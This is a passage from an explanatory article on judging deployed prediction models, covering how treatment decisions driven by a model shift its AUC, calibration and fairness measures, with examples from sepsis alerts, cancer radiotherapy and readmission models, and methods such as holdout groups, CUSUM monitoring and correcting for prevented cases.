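A developer can ask for a second rating weeks after a conversation, when the user has had time to act on the advice. Someone who liked being told to resign may feel differently after a month without a job. This follow-up survey should go to everyone who received the advice, including people who have stopped using the product. Stray and colleagues collected 16,823 survey responses at sign-up but only 3,739 in the last wave. They found no significant differences between people who dropped out and the rest of their sample, though people can still differ in ways that a survey doesn't measure.

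A recommendation platform can randomise the order of items in a small share of its traffic. This gives newer and lower-ranked items a chance to get clicks and provides exposure estimates for the rest of the traffic. To detect changes in taste, the platform has to keep some people on a different ranking for weeks or months, ideally starting when they join. Randomising single searches can't reveal them, because the same person sees both rankings.

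The most independent evidence comes from outcomes outside the product. Stray and colleagues used surveys to measure hostility between supporters of different parties. It fell by 0.027 standard deviations under the alternative feeds, even though people rated their experiences lower. Naveed and Fain had 198 other people revise emails with the AI's help. A language model then graded the final emails and found no significant difference in quality between versions of the AI. It was not given the version each person had used, but it may share some of the assistant's preferences.

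An outcome recorded elsewhere can still depend on the model. If a radiologist sees an AI's suggestion before writing the final diagnosis, that diagnosis may repeat the AI's mistake. A biopsy result, or the opinion of a second radiologist who hasn't seen the suggestion, is a better test of whether the suggestion was right.

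## Interpreting a change in accuracy after deployment

Even a hospital with sound outcome records can misread a change in its model's accuracy. In the readmission example, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.60 when phone calls helped the high-risk patients, and rose to 0.70 when the hospital denied them a rehabilitation place. A manager who judged these policies by the AUC would stop the calls and keep denying rehabilitation.

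*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, shows when a rise in the AUC indicates harm and when it indicates benefit.

### Better discrimination, worse survival

Their example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because of the side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients most likely to survive, assuming the side effects are worth it for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has taken it away from the people it helped most.

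Suppose that of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 would survive with radiotherapy and 65 without it. Of another 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 would survive with radiotherapy and 30 without it.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as before the model | 70 | 50 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 70 | 30 | 50% | 0.70 |
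| Only patients with fast tumours | 65 | 50 | 57.5% | 0.58 |

When a model gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of the dead who had the lower one. Before the model, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow tumours and 50 of the 80 who died had fast ones. Under the model's rule, both shares are 70 out of 100:

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{70}{120}+\tfrac{50}{80}\right)\approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{70}{100}+\tfrac{70}{100}\right)=0.70$$

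The 20 additional deaths all occur among patients with low scores, so the scores now separate survivors from the dead more cleanly. If the centre wanted to halve its use of radiotherapy, it could have treated only the fast tumours and lost five patients instead of 20, but that would look like the worse choice if judged by the AUC.

Doctors use some scores to decide which patients not to treat. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

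In the general version, a single feature divides patients into two groups. Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat a patient only if the model's prediction $f(x)$ is above a threshold $\lambda$. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model harmful for a group if that group's outcomes are worse than before. They call the model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the AUC on the new data is at least as high as on the old. This differs from the usual meaning, because a model can meet this definition without its predictions coming true. In the example, the ranking of patients improved even though patients with fast tumours had a score of 50% and only 30% of them survived.

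Harm in this sense covers only the outcome the model predicts, so withdrawing an effective treatment always counts as harmful, even if patients would accept a slightly lower chance of survival to avoid the side effects.

These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy before deployment, so a model with a high AUC in the development data or at other hospitals can still be harmful. The researchers also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects, and found harmful models whose AUC rose after deployment even where treatment effects were moderate. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

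### A table for reading the change

The two groups make it possible to infer harm or benefit from the AUC. The new rule changes the treatment of only one group. If doctors used to treat everyone, it is the group that loses treatment, and if they used to treat no one, it is the group that gains it. The AUC rises if this group's outcomes move away from the other group's and falls if they move closer. That gives eight cases:

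| Who gets treatment now | Past policy | AUC | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Rises | The others lost a treatment that helped them | Harmful |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Falls | The others lost a treatment that hurt them | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Rises | These patients gained a treatment that helps | Beneficial |
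| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Falls | These patients gained a treatment that hurts | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Rises | The others lost a treatment that hurt them | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Falls | The others lost a treatment that helped them | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Rises | These patients gained a treatment that hurts | Harmful |
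| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Falls | These patients gained a treatment that helps | Beneficial |

The cancer centre is in the top row and the hospital's phone calls are in the bottom one. The original table sorts cases by whether the predicted outcome is desirable, on the assumption that doctors treat patients with high predictions. The hospital that denied rehabilitation doesn't fit this assumption, because it predicted readmission, an undesirable outcome, but gave the treatment to patients with low predictions. To use the original table, the hospital would first have to restate its model as one that predicts staying at home.

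If a treatment helps everybody, giving it to the patients with the best predicted outcomes raises the AUC, and giving it to those at high risk lowers it. But whether patients are better off depends only on whether the model led doctors to add the treatment or to withdraw it, so a manager who knows that the treatment works doesn't need the AUC to judge this.

The table is valid only if doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the new rule treats exactly one of the two groups. The mix of patients must also stay the same. If the share of slow tumours rose from 50% to 80%, the AUC would fall from 0.60 to 0.57 even with no change in treatment or in either group's survival. Finally, nothing else that affects outcomes, such as a new drug or a bad flu winter, can have changed.

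The table can be wrong for models that give many different scores, as most do. Suppose three groups of 100 patients have readmission risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, and nurses start phoning the two higher-risk groups. The calls prevent ten readmissions in the middle group and make no difference in the top one. The AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.66 because the middle group's risk is now further below the top group's. According to the table, this rise would mean that the calls did harm, but they helped ten patients and left nobody worse off.

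The cancer centre itself could compare the survival of patients with fast tumours before and after the change. In the example, this takes only about half as many patients as detecting the rise in the AUC. The table is mainly for people who have only published AUC figures. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for checking afterwards whether a model deployed without a proper evaluation may have done harm. For new models, they prefer that hospitals run a randomised trial. Before-and-after comparisons of survival can mislead too, because other changes in care can happen at the same time.

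### Models that lose accuracy because they help

The case in the bottom row of the table is probably the most common in medicine, because doctors usually give extra care to patients at high risk. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out that the better a model and the treatment work together, the faster the model seems to deteriorate.

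Suppose a model raises an alert for 200 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 100 of the 1,000 would deteriorate, including 60 of the 200 with an alert. The model's sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients who had an alert, is then 60%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts followed by deterioration, is 30%.

| Cases that doctors prevent after an alert | Patients who deteriorate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC of the alerts |
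|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 30% | 0.72 |
| Half | 70 | 43% | 15% | 0.62 |
| All | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

If doctors prevent every case that the model catches, the alerts look worse than random, because the only patients who still deteriorate are the ones the model missed. The deterioration rate among patients without an alert stays at 5%, because nobody treated them differently.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published model based on health records. When the model raised an alert for an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with some probability. If that patient had a bad outcome, they changed it to a good one, again with some probability. The AUC dropped substantially as both probabilities approached 1, although the model's scores did not change.

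A hospital that sees such a drop may retrain the model or abandon it. A retrained model will predict low risk for these patients, which is correct only while they keep getting the extra treatment. Lenert and colleagues warn that retraining may not always be the best response and want models to include the treatment. The hospital should first check whether treatment decisions changed when the AUC fell. Regulators give this little attention in their guidance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the monitoring plans of the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency centre on predictive performance.

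### A low AUC for a sepsis model

A disappointing AUC may be a sign of success, though developers have an interest in interpreting it that way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest considering this possibility when interpreting a well-known evaluation of a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of health records software, had supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

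The study's figures make it unlikely that the model's success in preventing sepsis is the main explanation. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. These misses are real, because there was no alert that could have changed the outcome. Among patients without an alert, 5.4% had sepsis, which is not much lower than the 6.6% among all patients.

Doctors could still have prevented cases among patients with alerts. If the true sensitivity was 60%, not the measured 33%, the alerts must have prevented about 1,700 cases, or two out of every three that would otherwise have occurred among these patients. Without the model, sepsis would then have affected 11% of all stays instead of about 7%, an extraordinary reduction for a warning system to achieve.

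A drop in accuracy can also have more ordinary explanations. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but said that Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis and that the two teams differed on when it begins. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, so the low figure is not peculiar to one hospital.

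Feedback can also make a sepsis model look more accurate than it is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. To count as a case of sepsis, a patient needed signs of organ failure, a culture test for infection and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the test and the antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet this definition, and the alert is more likely to be counted as correct.

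The researchers acknowledge this problem but consider it less serious because the rate of sepsis was about the same as before and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version. A steady rate doesn't rule the problem out, however. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so some labels may have moved from patients whom the old version would have flagged to patients whom the new one did flag. The total would then stay the same, but the comparison would favour the new version. Cases prevented by the alerts would instead favour the old version. Nobody can tell from these data which effect was larger, though a difference as big as the one they found is unlikely to come from labels alone.

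### Calibration before and after

Calibration gives a clearer signal than the AUC in the cancer example. The model predicted a 50% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. This was accurate before deployment, but only 30% of these patients survived afterwards.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that is calibrated on the old data and a new rule that treats only one of the two groups. They prove that the model is also calibrated on the new data only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or it has no effect on the outcome. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then deploying it has not changed either group's outcomes.

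The proof takes one line. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be 1 if doctors used to treat patients with feature $x$ and 0 if they did not, and let $\pi_f(x)$ be the same for the new rule. If $s_1(x)$ and $s_0(x)$ are the survival rates with and without treatment, the change in the group's survival is

$$\big(\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\,\big(s_1(x)-s_0(x)\big)$$

For fast tumours, this is $(0-1)\times(0.5-0.3) = -0.2$. Since each group has its own score, a calibrated score equals the group's survival rate. If the same score is calibrated both before and after deployment, the survival rate has not changed, so one of the two factors must be zero.

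The researchers' conclusion that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions goes too far, because a decision can have aims other than improving the predicted outcome. Suppose radiotherapy did nothing for slow tumours, and the centre stopped giving it to patients with slow tumours. Their survival would stay at 70% and the model would remain calibrated, but 100 people would avoid the side effects.

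The result also depends on each group having its own score. In a real hospital, a score of 30% may cover many kinds of patients. Suppose 100 patients have that score. If calls prevent five readmissions among some and a misunderstanding on the phone causes five among others, 30 still return. The model then looks calibrated before and after deployment, although the calls changed ten outcomes.

This is consistent with aiming to publish predictions that come true, which requires calibration only on the data that arise after deployment. For planning the hospital's beds, a model that gives the phoned patients a 20% risk of returning is right. The hospital should not reject it for failing a test on records from before the calls, when 30% returned.

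However, a model that is calibrated on induced data can still cause harm. If the cancer centre retrains its model, patients with fast tumours get a score of 30%. The model is now calibrated, its AUC is 0.70, and further retraining will not change it. The centre keeps withholding radiotherapy from the same patients, and the new records contain no evidence that half of them used to survive. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same process in intensive care, where a retrained model learns from the deaths of patients who were denied ECMO.

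### Fairness measures shift as well

Organisations often check whether a model treats groups such as men and women equally, and many of the usual measures depend on outcomes. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a model can pass such a check in training and fail it in use, even if the same people apply and only the decisions change.

Three common fairness criteria differ in whether they still hold after deployment. Demographic parity requires the model to give each group positive predictions at the same rate. Equality of predictive values requires positive predictions to be right equally often in each group, and likewise negative predictions. Equalised odds requires equal error rates: among people who have the outcome, the model must miss the same share in each group, and among people who don't, it must wrongly flag the same share in each group.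 A model that satisfies demographic parity before deployment still satisfies it afterwards because that criterion doesn't involve outcomes, but the other two generally don't continue to hold.

In one simulation, a model predicts from income whether a loan applicant will become a homeowner. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the figure to 81%. Lenders at first approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups. About 45% of all low-income applicants in each group then become homeowners, so a negative prediction is right about 55% of the time in both.

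After deployment, the lenders try to help the poorer group by approving more of its applicants with negative predictions. If the approval rate rises to 90%, about 76% of these applicants become homeowners, so a negative prediction is right only 24% of the time. For the other group, it is still right 55% of the time. By this criterion, the model has become unfair to the poorer group because more of its members own homes.

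An audit can also make neglect look like good performance. Suppose two groups of patients have the same risks, but nurses can reach only one group by phone because the other speaks a different language. The AUC falls to 0.60 among the patients they reach and stays at 0.66 among the others. In an audit, the model would then appear to serve the second group better, even though those patients get no help from it.

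The 2026 sepsis study by Wong and colleagues audited the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major deviations. But the data came from hospitals where doctors were already responding to the alerts. If they responded differently to alerts for different groups, the audit could have missed a real difference in the model's accuracy.

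Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining fairness by counterfactual outcomes instead, for example by whether an applicant would become a homeowner without a loan. Loan decisions don't change that outcome, so a model that meets such a criterion in training still meets it in use, provided the applicants and their response to loans stay the same. But an organisation can't observe the outcome for anyone who got a loan, so it has to estimate it. It also has to compare what actually happens to each group, because a model can estimate every group's risk equally well while only one group gets loans.

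## Estimating how accurate the model would be without its own effects

A hospital that uses risk scores to decide whom to treat needs the scores to match what would happen without the model. This counterfactual accuracy can decline, for example when a disease changes or a laboratory adopts a new test. The hospital has to detect the decline while its doctors are preventing some of the events the model predicts.

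Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the model, 50 of these 100 would deteriorate, and so would 50 of the other 900. The positive predictive value and the sensitivity would both be 50%. Doctors treat 80 of the patients with alerts, which prevents 30 cases. Now 20 patients with alerts and 50 patients without alerts deteriorate, so the positive predictive value is 20% and the sensitivity is 20 out of 70, or 29%.

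The hospital would record the same figures if the treatment did nothing and the model had become so poor that only 20 of the 100 patients were ever going to deteriorate. It should repair the model in that case, but keep it if treatment is the reason so few patients deteriorated.

### Withholding alerts from a random group

The most direct way to tell the two cases apart is to have the model score every patient but hide the alerts for a random group. Doctors treat this group as they would without the model. If about half of the hidden alerts are followed by deterioration, the model is as accurate as it was.

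To estimate the predictive value to within five percentage points, the hospital needs about 385 hidden alerts, so it has to withhold alerts for about 3,850 patients. About 115 of these patients will deteriorate but would have stayed well if their doctors had seen the alert.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* that patients whose doctors saw an alert and decided not to treat them are no substitute for a random group, even though using them would put nobody at additional risk. Doctors may have left these patients untreated because they looked well.

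Whether withholding scores is acceptable depends on what the model predicts. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares two models. SPARRA, used in Scotland, estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors see the scores but also weigh many other things, so going without one probably does little harm, and none immediately. Epic's sepsis model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes, and a prompt response may save a life. Chislett and colleagues consider withholding those scores a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. Inaccurate scores are also more dangerous in such cases, so hospitals have the most to gain from checking the scores that are riskiest to withhold.

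Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients. A hospital system can instead withhold alerts at whole hospitals chosen at random, so that everyone in the same hospital gets the same care. This also keeps doctors from applying what they learn from visible alerts to similar patients whose alerts are hidden. If applying those lessons prevented ten of the 50 cases among patients with hidden alerts, the measured predictive value would fall from 50% to 40%.

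Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate how large the group should be if the hospital also uses it to retrain the model. They minimise the total cost

$$\ell(n)=k_1\,n+k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $n$ of $N$ patients go without a score at an average cost of $k_1$ each. The others get a score from a model trained on those $n$ patients, at an average cost of $k_2(n)$, which falls as $n$ grows. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method of estimation gave a best group size of about 10,300 and another gave 13,300. The expected number of cases was almost the same, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters in this range. The researchers had no access to the score's original data and used synthetic data made to resemble them.

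Clinicians don't always react to predictions enough for a model's own effects to matter. *Impact of a non-return-to-work prognostic model (WORRK) on allocation to rehabilitation* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians saw predictions for only one group of patients. In that group, 19% of patients ended up in a shorter rehabilitation programme, compared with 12% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. When clinicians react so little, withholding predictions does patients little harm, but the ordinary accuracy figures also need little correction.

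### Adding treatment to the model

Lenert and colleagues propose including treatment in the model, which doesn't require hiding any alerts. The model predicts a patient's risk from the usual features and from whether the patient gets treatment, so the hospital can compare treated patients' outcomes with predictions that account for the treatment.

Adding treatment to the model works only if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features would otherwise have had the same risk. Suppose 20% of patients who got antibiotics deteriorated, compared with 5% of the others, because doctors gave antibiotics to patients who looked sicker. If the records don't capture how sick they looked, the model will associate antibiotics with higher risk. Once alerts lead doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, the predicted risks rise while the actual risks fall. Ansari and colleagues point out that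 adding treatment can thus widen the gap between predictions and outcomes.

The hospital also needs a record of every relevant treatment. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any part of the British health system records interventions well enough. Balcarcel and colleagues want validation studies to include explicit treatment policies, which would at least make clear what care an accuracy figure assumes.

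### Comparing untreated patients with the same score

Treatment does not alter the outcomes of untreated patients, but most of these patients have low scores, so their overall error rate is a poor guide to the error rate for patients with alerts. That rate can also change just because doctors start to trust the model more. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, therefore compare untreated patients with others who have the same score.

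In the example, doctors left 20 of the patients with alerts untreated. If their choice had nothing to do with who would deteriorate, about ten of them will, and the hospital can see that the risk without treatment is still 50%. If doctors correctly picked out healthier patients, perhaps only four will deteriorate. The hospital can't work out the 50% risk from that rate, but it can still detect a change in the risk, provided the doctors' selection always lowers the rate by the same 30 points. Feng and colleagues prove that either condition is enough to monitor the model without estimating each patient's chance of treatment.

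Their procedure is a type of CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which engineers have long used to monitor factories. After each untreated patient, a computer updates running totals of the differences between observed and expected outcomes, one for each date the model might have started to decay. Random errors mostly cancel out, but a lasting error accumulates. The chart raises an alarm when the largest total crosses a limit. The researchers set this limit so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is, for example, 10%.

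They tried it on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, with a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after the operation. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the method raised an alarm in late 2020. The researchers suggest that the cause may have been the pandemic, which could have changed which patients had surgery or how healthy they were, or the department's new practices for anti-nausea drugs. The drug explanation would be a problem for the method because the researchers counted patients as having additional treatment only if they got at least two of the listed drugs, so a change in who got one drug could have altered outcomes in the "untreated" group.

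When doctors trust a model, they leave fewer high-risk patients untreated. Suppose the hospital needs 200 untreated patients with alerts to detect a certain loss of accuracy. It has to wait for 1,000 alerts if doctors treat 80% of patients with alerts, and 10,000 if they treat 98%.

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, doctors' greater trust in the model delayed detection of its decay when the decay was worst for patients with high scores. Trust made little difference when the decay was equally bad for patients with low scores, because doctors still left many of those patients untreated. Another method, which gives more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat, never detected the decay when trust was high. When very few such patients go untreated, the weights make the results too noisy, as with clicks on search results that hardly anyone sees.

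The procedure can also fail if doctors notice the decay. In one simulation, as soon as the model decayed, doctors began to rely more on a risk factor missing from the data. This partly hid the decay and reduced the chance of detecting it by 30%.

### Choosing which errors to monitor

A hospital also has to decide what kind of error should raise an alarm. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, simulated a model that predicts readmission risk with and without a follow-up appointment after five days. They compared three checks:

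- whether positive and negative predictions are right often enough on average
- whether they are right often enough in each of several subgroups
- whether the predicted risks are more extreme than the actual risks in any subgroup.

The third check was consistently the best at detecting decay among the methods that allowed for the effect of treatment. It needs no weights, so it works better when doctors nearly always follow the model. But it can also raise an alarm because the model was badly calibrated from the start, and its result is harder to explain to a manager than a predictive value.

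Assigning appointments partly at random sped up detection when the model's predictions had gone wrong for patients with an appointment, because doctors normally gave few appointments. It slowed detection when predictions had gone wrong for patients without one, because it left fewer such patients to observe. A hospital that suspects its predictions of untreated risk are wrong may therefore do better with ordinary records than with a costly experiment.

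A method that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm. The observed predictive value had already fallen when doctors began to act on the predictions, so the method was close to raising one before anything went wrong with the model.

### Adding back the prevented cases

Feng and colleagues' charts show that a model has probably changed, but not how accurate it now is. Ansari and colleagues estimate accuracy itself by working out how many cases the model's use prevented. They define its causal effect as

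$$\mathrm{CE}(M)=P(D)-P(D^{0})$$

where $P(D)$ is the observed rate of deterioration and $P(D^0)$ is the rate without the model. In the example, this is $0.07-0.10=-0.03$. The effect is negative because the model's use prevents cases.

They assume that the model affects only patients with alerts. The 50 cases among the other 900 patients would then have happened anyway, so all the prevented cases belong to patients with alerts. If $A$ stands for an alert and $\bar A$ for no alert, the corrected predictive value is

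$$P(D\mid A)-\frac{\mathrm{CE}(M)}{P(A)}=0.20+\frac{0.03}{0.10}=0.50$$

and the corrected sensitivity is

$$1-\frac{P(D\mid\bar A)\,P(\bar A)}{P(D)-\mathrm{CE}(M)}=1-\frac{0.05}{0.07+0.03}=0.50$$

Both return to 50%, their value without the model. The share of patients without an alert who stay well, 850 out of 900, needs no correction. Repeating the calculation for every possible alert threshold gives a corrected AUC.

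The hospital still needs to find $\mathrm{CE}(M)$. The simplest way is to assume that 10% of patients would still deteriorate without the model, as they did before. This assumption fails if patients have become sicker. Suppose 80 of the 900 patients without an alert now deteriorate instead of 50. Another 20 deteriorate after an alert, so the total is 100, the same as before the model. The hospital would conclude that the alerts prevented nothing and that the predictive value really is 20%, although it is still 50%.

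Ansari and colleagues instead multiply the effect of the treatment by the share of patients who get it, before and after deployment:

$$\mathrm{CE}(M)=E_{\text{post}}\,T_{\text{post}}-E_{\text{pre}}\,T_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $T$ is the share of all patients treated, and $E$ is the average effect of treatment on the treated patients' risk. If the treatment is new, $T_{\text{pre}}$ is zero. Of the 80 patients whom doctors treat after an alert, 40 would have deteriorated without treatment and 10 still do, so $E_{\text{post}}$ is $-30/80=-0.375$. Multiplying this by $T_{\text{post}}=0.08$ gives the required $-0.03$.

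If doctors already used the treatment, patients who would get it with or without the model appear in both terms and cancel out, leaving only those whose treatment changed because of the model. The hospital therefore doesn't need to know which decisions were due to an alert. Chislett and colleagues consider that impossible to establish in most cases.

### How well the correction works

Ansari and colleagues tested their formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and the observed predictive value about 65% below. If both were truly 50%, they would appear as 30% and 17.5%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, even when another new test also led clinicians to treat more patients.

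But the simulated clinicians didn't use any information missing from the records. Real doctors notice that a patient looks grey or confused, and treat that patient sooner. Treated patients are then sicker than the records suggest, so the treatment seems to work less well than it does. The simulation didn't test for this problem, which is called unmeasured confounding.

Suppose the hospital estimates that treatment lowers risk by 27.5 percentage points, when the true figure is 37.5. It then adds back 22 cases instead of 30, which gives a predictive value of 42% and a sensitivity of 46%. In general, the error in the predictive value is the error in the treatment effect multiplied by the number of additional treatments per alert, which here is $10\times 0.8=8$ points.

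By this formula, confounding hardly matters if the number of treatments can't rise, as in an intensive care unit that is always full. However, the formula assumes that the estimated treatment effect is off by the same amount before and after deployment. That is doubtful in a full unit, where the purpose of the alerts is to change which patients get a bed.

The correction also fails if the model affects patients who have no alert. Doctors may take the absence of an alert as reassurance and treat these patients less. If ten more of them deteriorate as a result, the formulas give 40% for both measures instead of 50%. In two of the four simulated scenarios, clinicians did treat patients less when there was no alert, and the estimates stayed close to the true values, but a hospital can't assume that its own estimates will too.

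If another new test also changes treatment, Ansari and colleagues use the pre-deployment rate of deterioration among patients without an alert. This can hide the decline in accuracy that the hospital is looking for. Suppose the model starts to miss more patients, so that 80 of those without an alert would deteriorate if given no new treatment, up from 50. The true sensitivity falls to 50 out of 130, or 38%. With the old figure of 50 missed patients, the formula counts the other 80 of the 130 as caught, and the sensitivity appears to rise to 62%.

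The method handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it does not yet cover a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

| Method | Result | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold alerts at random | Estimate of accuracy | Doctors treat the withheld group as they would without the model | Some patients miss a treatment that would have helped |
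| Add treatment to the model | Predicted risk with and without treatment | The records explain who gets treated | Detailed treatment records |
| Compare untreated patients with the same score | Alarm when predictions go wrong | Doctors' selection is unrelated to risk, or its effect stays constant | Long delays when doctors trust the model |
| Add back prevented cases | Estimate of accuracy | The treatment effect is known and only alerts change treatment | A separate study of the treatment |

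For decisions that are not urgent, such as how to prevent an admission next year, a small withheld group is probably best because it needs the fewest assumptions. For urgent treatments, a hospital could use the treatment effect from an earlier randomised trial to estimate how many cases were prevented, then add them back. This avoids confounding from the hospital doctors' choices about whom to treat, but the trial's patients may have benefited more or less than the hospital's. Every method also needs recorded outcomes, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes as often delayed, costly or unavailable.

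### What "without the model" means after years of use

These methods estimate different things. Feng and colleagues' first study monitors a patient's risk under standard care alone. Ansari and colleagues estimate the risk under the care doctors gave before the model, when some patients would have had the additional treatment anyway. A withheld group shows what happens under today's care without the alerts.

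The three can differ. Suppose 60 of the 100 patients with alerts would deteriorate with standard care alone, and 50 under the care of five years ago, when doctors spotted some of them unaided. Doctors who have come to rely on alerts may spot fewer, so 55 would deteriorate if the alerts stopped. The model's predictive value is then 60%, 50% or 55%. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the first figure. The second becomes less relevant each year, as fewer staff remember working without the model.

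One could give up on all three and require only that scores match what happens under current care. That would suit the manager who plans the hospital's beds, but it can lead to worse treatment decisions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe patients whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat a share of these patients equal to the score, repeated retraining settles at a score of about 36%. That score is accurate for the group, but doctors treat about 36% of these patients instead of the 50% they would treat if the score showed the untreated risk.

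Still, higher counterfactual accuracy doesn't guarantee better care. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) says the assumption that a better-performing model always leads to better outcomes is probably invalid outside a narrow range of settings. It assumes instead that better overall performance improves outcomes for patients whose prediction is right and worsens them for patients whose prediction is wrong. This could happen if doctors follow a model with a good record more closely, even when it is wrong.

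## Testing whether using the model improves outcomes

A hospital can use a model with accurate risk estimates and still help no patients. Van Basshuysen uses the term "felicity" for whether using a model achieves anything. Here, that depends on how many of the flagged patients get help and how much the help benefits them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a readmission model at Duke University whose users could offer help to only about 25% of the patients it flagged.

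Suppose such a model flags 1,000 patients with a 30% risk of readmission, and help from staff lowers a patient's risk by a third. If staff reach 250 of them, they prevent 25 readmissions. A better model that flags 1,000 patients with a 36% risk would raise this to 30 if staff still reached 250. Reaching 500 patients with the old model would raise it to 50.

Duke also tried alerts from the National Early Warning Score, which uses vital signs such as pulse and temperature to rate how unwell patients are. The system sent 175,357 alerts in a year, more than 100 a day for some patients, and nurses ignored 86% of them. Bedoya and colleagues found no detectable change in deaths or transfers to intensive care among 85,322 patients at two hospitals. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, says the effect of such systems may depend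 on everything from data collection to treatment, not just the algorithm's accuracy.

### Comparing before and after

Bedoya and colleagues compared patients before and after the alerts began. This is the easiest design because a hospital needs only its own records, but anything else that changed at the same time also affects the result. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that such changes may strongly distort studies of warning scores.

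At the University of California, San Diego, Boussina and colleagues compared the 705 days before a sepsis model called COMPOSER came into use with the 145 days after. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%, which would mean 22 lives saved. But the earlier period began in January 2021, during the pandemic, and the later one covers only five months.

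Using a model can also change which patients are diagnosed. Suppose 11 of 100 patients with sepsis die. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose 20 milder cases that they would have missed, and all 20 patients would have survived anyway, then 11 of 120 die. Mortality falls from 11% to 9.2%, about as much as in San Diego, although the alerts saved nobody. A hospital can avoid this mistake by counting deaths among all its patients.

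The date of the change matters too. If a hospital buys a warning system after an unusually bad winter, deaths will probably fall the next year even if the system has no effect.

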